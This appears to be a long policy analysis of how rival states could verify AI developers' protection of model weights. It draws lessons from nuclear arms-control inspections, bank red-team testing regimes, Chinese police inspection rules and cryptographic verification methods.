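When the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready that February, the Soviets disagreed, raising concerns about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of its magnetic tapes. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at the plant, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about "what design details it might reveal".

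On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced that it was leaving. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister. They did, and Lifflander and his colleagues shone torches inside and saw the three stages an SS-25 should have. The railcar then left without a scan, as did two more that day after manual inspection.

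The US secretary of state protested formally. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to measure. The machine was in use by the end of March. According to Lifflander, the Americans had classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which made it easier to settle. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that success in settling such disputes often depended more on politics than on technology.

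The Americans already had the right to measure the second stage, and most of the argument was about what else the machine might do, reveal or keep. An AI agreement should therefore specify, before the first visit, what each instrument will record and who will keep the recordings. It also needs a fallback like the open canister, so that inspectors still have something to check if an instrument is disputed.

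### How the hosts handled their visitors

American officials expected the Soviet teams to include intelligence officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* reported that after ten Soviet inspectors visited a General Dynamics plant in San Diego in 1988, one official predicted "FBI agents hanging from the rafters" at every visit.

This kind of spying had precedents. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* repeated a Soviet defector's story that earlier visitors to American aircraft plants had worn shoes with sticky soles, which picked up metal filings and revealed the alloys in use. It also said that American inspectors would look for the names of programme leaders, the quality of the engineers and unusually heavy power lines. An AI developer's exposure list would include similar facts. But the article describes what officials expected before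 the inspections began, not what either side later learned.

At Magna, every employee received security training, and American escorts stayed with the inspectors at all times. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who led the On-Site Inspection Agency, said the escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The Soviets spoke at local clubs and went to sports events under escort, but could not visit private homes. American host teams included counterintelligence officers and had rehearsed what to do if an inspector asked to defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. In early rehearsals, Lajoie found that too many guards stood too close, which made the hosts look as if they had something to hide.

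The rules at Votkinsk were tighter. The Americans lived in a compound of about two and a half acres and had to request permission 24 hours before leaving it. An American nurse there wrote that the Soviets often refused. Anyone who went out had an escort and could travel no more than 30 miles.

The local branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service, assumed that all 30 Americans were spies, according to The Moscow Times' *A Tale of Love and Friendship*, a review of Lifflander's memoir. Lifflander married a Soviet woman who was supposed to be watching him for the KGB. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* says that the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young female language graduates to work with a mostly male American team, and that at least six marriages followed. The marriages show how little escorts can do to keep people apart when they meet every day for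 years, though they do not show that anyone gave away secrets.

An AI developer should therefore prefer short inspections over resident inspectors. The escorts should change often and come from the host government, not from the developer's own security engineers, whom a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit. A few engineers may still have to operate equipment during a test, but they need not eat or travel with the inspectors.

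The choice of inspectors created another risk. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, a large defence contractor, because the US government wanted to keep its new agency small. If a state staffed an AI inspection the same way, the contractor might compete directly with the developer. The inspected side should be able to exclude such companies.

The United States later set up a permanent programme to prepare for foreign visits. The Pentagon started it in 1990, and its members included the CIA and the FBI, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) instructs the programme to analyse the threats that inspections pose and to send trained teams, with counterintelligence support, to military sites and defence contractors that ask for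 help. It also allows paid help for industrial sites outside the defence sector, so an American AI developer might not have to prepare for a foreign visit alone.

### Counting warheads under covers

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads were built.

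Each country could make up to 18 visits a year. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), ten were to bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service, and eight were to places such as storage sites, test ranges and closed bases. Inspectors came from lists of names that the two governments had exchanged in advance, so each host could investigate people and object to them before they travelled. A team had no more than ten members, and escorts stayed with them throughout.

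At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose a missile. The host's crew exposed the front section but covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. The covers could hide the warheads' exact form, as long as inspectors could still count them.

If the host declared that an object on a missile was not nuclear, inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector. They measured the background radiation and then the object, and a reading no higher than the background supported the claim. They could not use the detector on declared warheads, because the radiation might reveal something about the design. Inspectors therefore used it only to confirm that objects were not nuclear, which revealed very little.

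The treaty avoided the problem for bombers by using a counting rule that treated each one as carrying one warhead, however many it could hold. The resulting total was inaccurate, but each side could check it by counting aircraft, without looking inside them.

Morić and Korda note that the visits were never thorough enough to catch every deception. The visits were meant to gradually build confidence in the data that the two sides exchanged. The negotiators made a political judgement that 18 visits were enough, and the number is "neither sacred nor immutable".

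The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, complaining that the United States was demanding access while denying it to Russians, according to ScheerPost (2022). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and inspections. Both countries said they still kept to the limits, but this became harder to check as the last shared data aged.

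New START expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Neither country now has the right to inspect the other under the treaty. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, but that alone would not have restored inspections.

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement without inspectors. States would expose their weapons to each other's satellites, for instance by opening silo doors at agreed times. This would be less precise than inspections, but it could reveal only what is visible to satellites. Two AI powers could not use satellites this way, so if their inspections stopped, they would lose nearly all their evidence about each other's security.

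### Cameras over each other's territory

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. It eventually had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. A host could change a proposed route for flight safety but not to protect a secret site, so it relied on the treaty's limits on cameras for protection.

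Ordinary cameras could record details no smaller than 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Before a new camera entered service, experts from the member states could examine it and study test pictures to find the lowest height at which the aircraft could use it. The host could inspect the aircraft before each mission or insist on supplying its own. The host's staff flew on board to make sure the crew kept to the agreed route and used only approved sensors. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *On-Site Inspection & Building Capacity Directorate* lists technical inspectors and flight representatives among the staff the agency provided. Both sides had the pictures afterwards, and any other member could buy a copy. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

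In May 2020, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. One of his reasons was that Russia appeared to be using images from the treaty's flights to help it target critical infrastructure in America and Europe with conventional missiles. Defenders of the treaty replied that Russia's satellites already showed the same things, and that anyone could buy commercial satellite images that were about as sharp.

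A table that Morić and Korda reproduce from a 1996 US government brief makes the American complaint more plausible. It estimates the image resolution needed for different purposes. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can identify a vehicle precisely, but studying its equipment in detail takes a resolution finer than half a centimetre. Thirty centimetres is enough for detailed technical analysis of a bridge or a port, so the limit protected such sites much less than it protected vehicles.

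The reply is still strong, because the danger depends on how much the flights added to what Russia already had. They probably added something, since an aircraft can fly below clouds and at times when no satellite is overhead. Outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing what Russia's own satellites can see. Washington had other complaints, including Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, so the mapping charge does not fully explain its decision.

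The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021. Sharing pictures had helped members trust the results, but it also meant that a state outside the treaty might still get the pictures from its allies. If members of an AI agreement share inspection results, the agreement should therefore specify what happens to those results when a member leaves.

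### Which rules suit an AI site

| Rule | How the treaties used it | Use at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Count objects without opening them | Covered warheads, closed canisters | Good for servers, doors and network connections, but not for how well they work |
| Let the host inspect or supply the instruments | Soviet approval of the X-ray scanner, camera certification | Good if the instruments are simple |
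| Measure only to show that something is absent | Radiation detector on non-nuclear objects | Good for a few claims, such as that a room contains no radio transmitter |
| Fix the route | Perimeter patrols, agreed flight plans | Good if inspectors still choose what to test |
| Cap the number of visits | 18 inspections or 42 flights a year | Good only with a much lower cap |

Of these limits, the host's control of instruments probably transfers best to AI sites. The measuring tapes used at Magna left no record except what an inspector wrote down. The scanner at Votkinsk caused the most serious dispute at either plant. Inspectors at an AI site should bring no phones, laptops or recorders. If they need a portable instrument, the host could choose it at random from identical copies, as it could with permanent monitors. If the host supplies the instrument, inspectors should first test it on an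 example where both sides know the right answer, since a rigged instrument might always show a pass.

A fixed route also works well indoors, because the host's counterintelligence staff can walk it beforehand and remove or cover anything sensitive. The danger is that the host prepares only what lies along the route, as the Soviets did when they repaved roads and repainted walls at a chemical depot before an international visit. To reduce this danger, the host could choose the corridor and let the inspectors choose the server, as long as the corridor passes every server they might pick.

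Caps on visits to AI developers would need to be far lower than those in the treaties. New START's 18 visits a year covered a whole country's missile, submarine and bomber sites, so inspectors might not return to the same building for years. If the same cap applied to a developer with three data centres, each would receive six visits a year, and the inspectors would soon know the buildings well. One or two visits a year to each developer would be safer, but if something went wrong between visits, the inspecting side might not learn of it for months.

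Counting is the hardest rule to transfer, although some research on AI treaties is optimistic about the nuclear precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews half a century of nuclear inspections and concludes that, with enough preparation, the main challenges of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Governments told each other where their nuclear bases were and let foreign inspectors get close to secret equipment. The strongest verification systems had no known major failures. But Baker focuses mainly on computer chips, which inspectors can count much as they counted missiles.

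The treaty counted each covered object as one warhead, whatever was under the cover, so inspectors could compare their count with the host's declaration. Security has no similar unit to count. A developer with ten barriers may be easier to rob than one with three if a single administrator can switch off all ten. To find that out, an inspector would have to learn how the barriers work, which is the kind of detail the covers were meant to hide.

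Counts can still support narrower claims. If a developer declares that 40 servers can release the weights and 12 people can approve a copy, inspectors can check both numbers using codes instead of names. If 60 people can approve copies a year later, the rival knows that this control has probably weakened, without learning who they are.

The bomber rule may also be useful. A developer could agree to treat every server capable of holding the weights as if it did hold them, and to protect them all to the same standard. Inspectors could then pick any of those servers to test without learning where the weights are. The developer would pay to protect many machines that hold nothing valuable, and the rule would not cover a copy of the weights on a device the developer had left off the list.

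## Testing defences without letting a rival rehearse an attack

Counting the people who can approve a copy of the weights shows only how widely a developer has shared that power. Finding out whether somebody could take a copy without approval requires a penetration test, in which testers try to do so.

A developer's documents describe how its defences are meant to work. They may state that an unusual transfer of data sets off an alarm and that guards respond within ten minutes. A test may show that the alarm works but nobody checks it at night, or that two barriers each work but leave a gap between them. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out rules for testing banks in this way. It distinguishes ordinary penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation, from "red team" tests, in which the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker and target the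 whole organisation, including its staff. A developer that claims it can withstand a state's intelligence service needs a red team test, because such a service would attack the developer's weakest point.

### Why a test is also a rehearsal

Testers learn which routes work and which to avoid next time, as well as how quickly the defenders react and what the defenders fail to notice. So a developer that keeps its alarm coverage secret from inspectors may still reveal it to testers.

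Reports from bank security tests show how much testers learn. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs compulsory tests of large financial firms, requires testers to list the attack paths that worked and those that failed. The defenders then list which of the testers' actions they detected. Anyone with both reports can work out which actions went undetected, and a rival state could use the information a bank needs to improve its alarms to plan a theft.

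A rival's testers could also find a way in but report that every attempt had failed, and the developer would then leave the weakness unfixed. The inspected side therefore cannot trust a clean result from a rival that wants to steal the model.

A state with permission to attack a developer's systems can also use the test as cover for a real theft. Defenders who know that a foreign team may be testing them may dismiss a genuine intrusion as part of the test, and a state caught intruding can claim that its testers strayed outside the agreed limits.

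### Five ways to arrange a test

| Arrangement | What the rival can believe | What the rival learns | How the host could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | Nearly everything, since it knows its own testers' skill | Working routes, reaction times and gaps in the alarms | Warn the defenders or tighten security during the test |
| The rival chooses the targets and a trusted third party attacks | The result, if it trusts the testers' skill and honesty | Whatever the testers report to it | Warn the defenders, hide systems or put pressure on the testers |
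| The host's own team attacks while the rival watches | Only that the attempts it saw were real | Almost as much as if it had attacked, plus some of the host's own methods | Tell the team to avoid the weak points |
| Testers attack a replica | That the replica is secure | The design, if the replica is accurate and the rival has access to it | Make the replica more secure than the original |
| Testers release only a pass or fail | As much as it trusts whoever decides | One answer, which helps a thief if it is a fail | Make the test easy or influence the verdict |

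Letting the rival watch the host's own team test the defences is probably the worst of the five options. The team knows where the weak points are and can avoid them convincingly, while the rival sees how everything else works. The ECB allows banks to use their own staff as testers only in exceptional circumstances, partly because those staff already know what the bank can detect. An AI developer under foreign inspection has less interest than a bank in learning the truth about its defences, because it mainly wants a good verdict.

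A replica of the working site lets testers try things that might shut down a real data centre. But a replica accurate enough to prove much would also give a rival somewhere to practise an attack as often as it liked. Replicas also leave out human lapses, such as those of a tired night shift or an employee who holds a door open. They are most useful when neutral testers want to try something too disruptive for the live system. Neutral inspectors should first compare a random sample of the replica's settings with those of the real system, and the developer should dismantle the replica after the test.

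The pass-or-fail rule limits what testers release and can be combined with other arrangements, provided the rival does not see the test. In the most promising combination, the rival chooses the objective, a third party carries out the attack, and the rival receives a short statement of the result. Banks and their regulators already work in a similar way.

### Borrowing rules from bank tests

British financial regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator chooses which important services to test and the bank proposes the systems behind them. The two then agree on what the testers should try to achieve. A CBEST assessment usually takes nine to twelve months, including about 14 weeks for the penetration test.

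An AI agreement could divide the choices in the same way, with the developer giving the list of systems only to the neutral testers. The rival would choose an objective, which TIBER-EU calls a "flag", such as removing a dummy file that has the same protection as the model weights. To stop the developer from guarding the dummy better than the weights, the testers should place it on a server chosen at random from those that can hold weights.

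CBEST and TIBER-EU require tests on live systems, with few exceptions, and keep the defenders unaware of them. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test and can halt it to prevent damage. An AI developer would need the same power, but could abuse it by halting the test when testers got close to the dummy file. The final statement should record any halt. The testers should also log every action, and the control group should compare each alarm with the log on the same day, so that nobody mistakes a real intruder for a tester.

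The EU regulation sets standards for outside testers. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. The testing company must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct. The testers may not work for a threat-intelligence supplier that is also helping to defend the bank. The authority can block a choice of testers that breaks national security law.

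Two rival governments would each want such a right, capped in the same way as the right to refuse inspectors. They should also pay the testers jointly and choose the testing company by lot from an agreed list. Banks hire their own testers, which gives a bank some influence over testers who want to work for it again.

The Bank of England warns that a bank might cheat by leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, tipping off its defenders, altering the final report or pressing the testers for a good result. Testers who suspect this must tell the regulator. Under TIBER-EU, the official overseeing a test can refuse to recognise it if there are strong signs of cheating. A neutral official could have the same power under an AI agreement. But a regulator can also order a bank to repeat the test, and nobody has comparable authority over two rival states.

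Ethical limits also restrict what these tests can cover. TIBER-EU forbids testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, although a real intelligence service might do all three. Testers can start with a staff account to see how much damage a disloyal employee could do, but this does not show how easily a foreign service could recruit one.

### Who receives the results

CBEST reports use a code name for the bank, and the bank has to remove staff names, server names and other technical details before the regulator sees them. But the regulator can ask for copies of every draft and all supporting information. An AI agreement between rivals should leave out that right, because it would defeat the purpose of the redactions.

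The European rules on sharing results between countries would also reveal too much if rivals used them. When a bank operates in several EU countries, the authorities in those countries can observe the test. They receive the repair plan and a summary of the weaknesses found and the attack paths used, although the authority in charge can have sensitive information removed from the summary.

They also receive an attestation, a signed statement that the test followed the rules. It gives the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack phase and the documents that the authority examined, but no findings. A version of this attestation, with codes instead of system names, is about as much as a rival should get. It would also need to state whether the testers could still reach the agreed objective after the developer had made its repairs, because a rival would want to know this and neither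 CBEST nor TIBER-EU declares a pass or a fail.

The British regulators also publish lessons for the whole financial sector from recent tests, as in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). An anonymous summary can conceal which bank had a weakness because there are many banks. But a country may have only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a rival could often guess from a similar summary which one had a particular weakness.

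### When the inspector may also be an intruder

China's police have had broad powers to test companies' networks since November 2018. The original rules, *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018, translated into English by Stanford's DigiChina project), let police enter offices and computer rooms, copy information relevant to the inspection and check how security measures were working. Police could also test a network remotely for weaknesses, and could hire private security companies to help.

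The rules contained safeguards. Police had to announce the time and scope of a remote test, either to the company or publicly, and were not allowed to disrupt the network. They had to keep what they learned secret and use it only to maintain cybersecurity. Officers who abused these powers could be punished. But the rules gave the company no way to check what the police had copied or how they used it. A company representative was supposed to sign the record of an on-site inspection and could object to it, but only the police and any contractors signed the record of a remote test.

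*China's New Cybersecurity Measures Allow State Police to Remotely Access Company Systems*, an analysis by the American security company Recorded Future, interpreted the rules as allowing remote penetration tests of almost any business in China. Recorded Future had earlier warned that security reviews of foreign technology by an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service, could reveal weaknesses for the ministry to exploit. The police belong to a different ministry. Both warnings concern what the law made possible, and neither shows that anyone used an inspection to prepare an intrusion.

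China replaced the 2018 rules on 1 October 2026. The new measures cover vulnerability detection and penetration testing, according to *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection*, a notice from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China. They also state more explicitly that police inspections cover data processing and algorithms, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026).

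Chinese police may already test AI developers' defences, and Beijing could offer the results to Washington as evidence. Washington would have little reason to accept them without knowing how hard the police had tried to break in. For an American company that runs systems in China, the risk is that the police learn about defences it also uses at home.

The 2018 rules also show why a promise about how testers will use information is not enough. Under an AI agreement, testers should work only from machines that the host supplies, and both sides should sign the log of a remote test. The host would then know what the testers did and what data left the site.

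### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose neutral testers try 20 times to remove the dummy file and fail every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 14%. Twenty failures are therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than about 14%, but they do not show that it is zero.

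To find the upper limit for any number of attempts, n, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even a 5% chance of success per attempt is too high if a thief can keep trying. With 14 independent attempts, the thief would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

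Testers can repeat a simple check 59 times, such as asking a server to release a file with only one approval, but they cannot repeat a whole attack campaign that often. An EU bank test uses at least three attack scenarios and lasts at least 12 weeks, so running 59 of them one after another would take more than 13 years. If a bank stopped all three scenarios in a single test, the result would still be consistent with an attack success rate as high as 63%, according to the table. Such tests are therefore better treated as a way to find weaknesses than as a measure of security.

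Real attempts are also not independent. The same testers bring the same tools and blind spots to each attempt, so if one misses a weakness, the next probably will too. Suppose the 20 attempts consist of four methods tried five times each, and every repeat gives the same result as the first. The testers then have only four independent results, and the plausible success rate rises to 53%. Attempts can also influence each other, because defenders who notice one become more alert and testers learn from their failures.

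The test attempts are also not comparable with a real theft. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and fewer constraints than testers. Thieves also choose the route that looks most likely to work, so an average success rate across several routes can make a site look safer than it is. But the control group sometimes helps testers past a barrier to save time, and a success with such help does not show that a thief could have succeeded alone.

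The inspecting side should therefore ask for different kinds of attempt before more of the same kind. Two competent teams working separately with different tools may reveal more than one team making twice as many attempts. The percentages are useful for a single control that testers can check repeatedly, but nobody should use one to describe the security of a whole site.

### AI systems that find weaknesses

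Finding a flaw in software used to take scarce experts a long time. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. The Microsoft team's work on Linux in 2026 is a more recent example.

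AI systems that can find software flaws lower the value of some test findings. If a test reveals a flaw in a product that anyone can buy, a rival with good AI systems might soon have found it anyway, so the developer should repair it quickly instead of counting on secrecy. Findings about how one developer has arranged its defences, or about what its staff overlook, keep more of their value because a rival cannot get them by studying the products itself. AI also makes these findings easier to use, since a rival that knows roughly where a weakness lies can search there first.

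A good result also goes out of date faster, because a developer that changes nothing for six months may still become easier to steal from as attackers get better tools. Under EU law, significant banks must undergo one of these tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Three years is too long for an AI developer to wait between tests. It should repeat at least the automated part whenever attackers gain markedly better tools or it makes a major change to its network.

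AI systems could also carry out some of the attempts. They would make 299 attempts affordable, though copies of one model would tend to miss the same weaknesses, so their attempts would provide much less evidence than the table indicates. Their main advantage for counterintelligence is that the host can erase them, whereas a human tester would leave remembering the network. A neutral body could install an AI tester on the host's machines, let it report only to the developer, and then watch the host wipe it.

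The rival would still need to know that the AI tester was competent and that the host had not weakened it. Planting faults for it to find could test its skill, as with neutral inspectors. The host would have to vet the tester like any other device and keep it away from systems outside the agreed list. For now, an AI tester could handle repetitive software checks, but human testers are still needed to find out how staff respond to a stranger at the door or a plausible phone call.

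### Fixing, disclosing and retesting

A first test will almost certainly find weaknesses. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator's count of 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST assessments, or about 36 per assessment. A successful tactic may be only one step towards a target, so testers did not necessarily reach their objective 469 times. But the count suggests that requiring a clean first result would encourage developers to hide problems or demand an easy test.

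The developer should first use its own testers and repair the weaknesses they find, before any foreign government has a stake in the result. The neutral team then tests the site and reports weaknesses only to the developer, which should repair any serious one at once, even in the middle of the test. CBEST already allows this at the stage when specialists gather information for the attack. The testers can then continue as if the weakness were still open, to learn what an attacker could have reached through it.

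The developer also needs a deadline for repairs. British regulators may follow a bank's repairs for six to twelve months or longer, which would give a reluctant AI developer time to stall. A shorter limit, perhaps 30 days for software and longer for hardware, would put pressure on the developer without exposing the weakness to the rival. If the developer missed the deadline, the rival would be told only that the claim remained unverified. That could still hint at a weakness, so the rival should be told the same thing when a test ends early for other reasons.

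The neutral team then returns to try the successful routes again. China's 2018 rules are a useful precedent because they required police to re-inspect a company within three working days of its deadline or of its request for an earlier check. A retest needs far fewer attempts than an open-ended search. If a route worked half the time before the repair and the repair did nothing, five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time. The testers should also try closely related routes, because a repair may block one route and leave a similar one open.

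The rival should receive its attestation only after the retest. It can then learn that the testers met the agreed standard, that the developer repaired the weaknesses they found, and that the testers could no longer reach the dummy file. It does not need to know how many weaknesses there were or where they were.

The governments also have to decide what to do if the testers find a real intruder. TIBER-EU allows a bank to suspend the test in that case. At an AI developer, a theft in progress could endanger both countries, so there is reason to tell the rival quickly, perhaps through the new US–Chinese incident channel. But the intruder may be working for the rival. The developer should first contain the intrusion and preserve the evidence. Its government should then warn the rival government that weights may have been stolen, without revealing how the defenders found out.

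## Proving that defences work without showing them

An inspector who receives only a yes or no can pass little secret information to their own government. Arms-control researchers have tried for decades to develop inspections of this kind for nuclear warheads, whose radiation reveals part of their design. New START inspectors avoided the problem by using radiation detectors only on objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. However, someone has to measure a warhead's secret properties to confirm that it is real.

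An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to Russian visitors on a plutonium weapon component. The equipment checked six properties, including whether the object held more than an agreed amount of plutonium, but the visitors saw only pass or fail.

The host worries that such a device secretly stores or transmits the full measurement, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns every answer into a pass. Each would like to be the last to examine it, but once the device has measured a warhead, the host will not let a foreigner open it. Choosing at random from identical copies does not help if they share a design flaw. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an experimental version of the device with a processor from 1975. The processor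 has only a few thousand transistors, few enough to examine, whereas Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion. Nobody making the older processor in the 1970s could have planned to rig a warhead inspection.

### Comparing warheads without recording an image

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Inspectors first pick a reference warhead they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. They then fire neutrons through the reference and each warhead they want to check, and count how many reach detectors on the far side.

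Those counts would normally form an image of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Suppose that total is 1,000. Where a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host loads 700, and where it lets 900 through, the host loads 100. Every detector then reads about 1,000 for a genuine warhead, so the totals contain no information about its shape. A fake that lets 400 through at the first position produces 1,100 there. Random variation is only about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so the extra 100 stands out.

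The host could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. The inspectors therefore wait until the detectors are loaded, then choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. A cheating host has a 50% chance of guessing their choice in any one round and about a 3% chance of guessing it in all five rounds.

Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on metal cubes rather than warheads. The method can only show that two objects match, so if the reference object were fake, matching fakes would also pass. A failed comparison also reveals something about where the objects differ.

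### Signed attestations

A developer's equivalent of the reference warhead is an approved configuration, the exact software and settings that a machine should run. An inspector can check a machine against it using an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that hardware or software produces about its own state. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the hashes with a built-in key and includes a random number that the inspector has just supplied, so the developer cannot replay an old answer. The inspector then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

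All of this depends on the chip keeping its signing keys secret. TEE.fail, an academic paper published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the signing keys from some processors. An inspected developer has physical access to its own servers, so it could extract a key and use it to sign false attestations.

Rivals also have reason to distrust the manufacturers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* says states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks current chip security is probably enough for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined United States or China. Outside reviewers often assume the chip is secure. NCC Group (2025),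 a security company, spent 100 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute service, but its review did not cover the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's chip security.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Distributed Security* (2026) gives three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Glaser, Barak and Goldston get a similar result using neutrons, whereas the computer version relies on mathematics.

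A developer could use such a proof to show that every fingerprint on a sealed list matches an approved configuration, without revealing which machine runs which. But the proof covers only the data the developer supplies, so it would still be valid if the developer left a machine off the list.

The idea has support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Even if that is right, the surrounding system may still reveal other things. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for proving how a commercial AI service produced its answers, lists what remains visible, including response times, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the dates of model updates and a public log of outages.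 The scheme deliberately leaves out a running count of requests, which would show how busy the service was.

Efficiency is another difficulty. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to mathematical limits on how efficiently a computation can be checked when it relies on outside resources, even when privacy isn't required. Comparing stored fingerprints is much simpler and should avoid those limits.

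### Code that both sides approve

In a third method, the two sides agree on a program, run it on secret data and release only the result. The program runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions. Each also provided a mock version in the same format with invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the originals. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules for its inputs and outputs, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The model and questions travelled over an encrypted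 channel to an enclave on a Microsoft cloud machine with an H100 chip. The researcher who started the test received the result, and the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a program and run it fairly quickly, but it put no real secrets at risk. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues warn that in a larger system, the timing of messages between chips could leak information.

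Harack nevertheless wrote that the approach "could be applied at scale today". But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial never protected either side's actual secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second trial that did. Outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google model with unpublished questions, without seeing the model's weights or letting Google see the questions. But the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust chips in Google's physical custody.

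For a security check, the program would read configuration records instead of questioning a model. Because the developer would have to jointly approve the program, it would know exactly what the program looks for. This does little harm if the program checks every machine, but if it samples only a few logs, a developer that knows which ones can remove signs of problems from them beforehand.

### Monitoring hardware for rivals

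Some engineers are trying to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. A passive splitter, which contains no electronics, divides the light in an optical fibre so that each side can examine the same signal with its own equipment.

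The inspecting side's device hashes the traffic and sends out only the signed hashes. *A System Overview*, which Cankaya also wrote, explains that the host receives a copy of everything the device sends and recalculates the hashes, so the device cannot hide stolen data among them. The host keeps the original traffic. Later, the inspecting side picks random samples, and the host must load the matching data into an isolated on-site computer, which releases only an agreed answer. If the host has altered the data, its hash will not match the signed one.

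Cankaya designed this system mainly to check how states use AI, but its records could also help show whether weights had left through a monitored cable. *A System Overview* sets a target cost of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It also says that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

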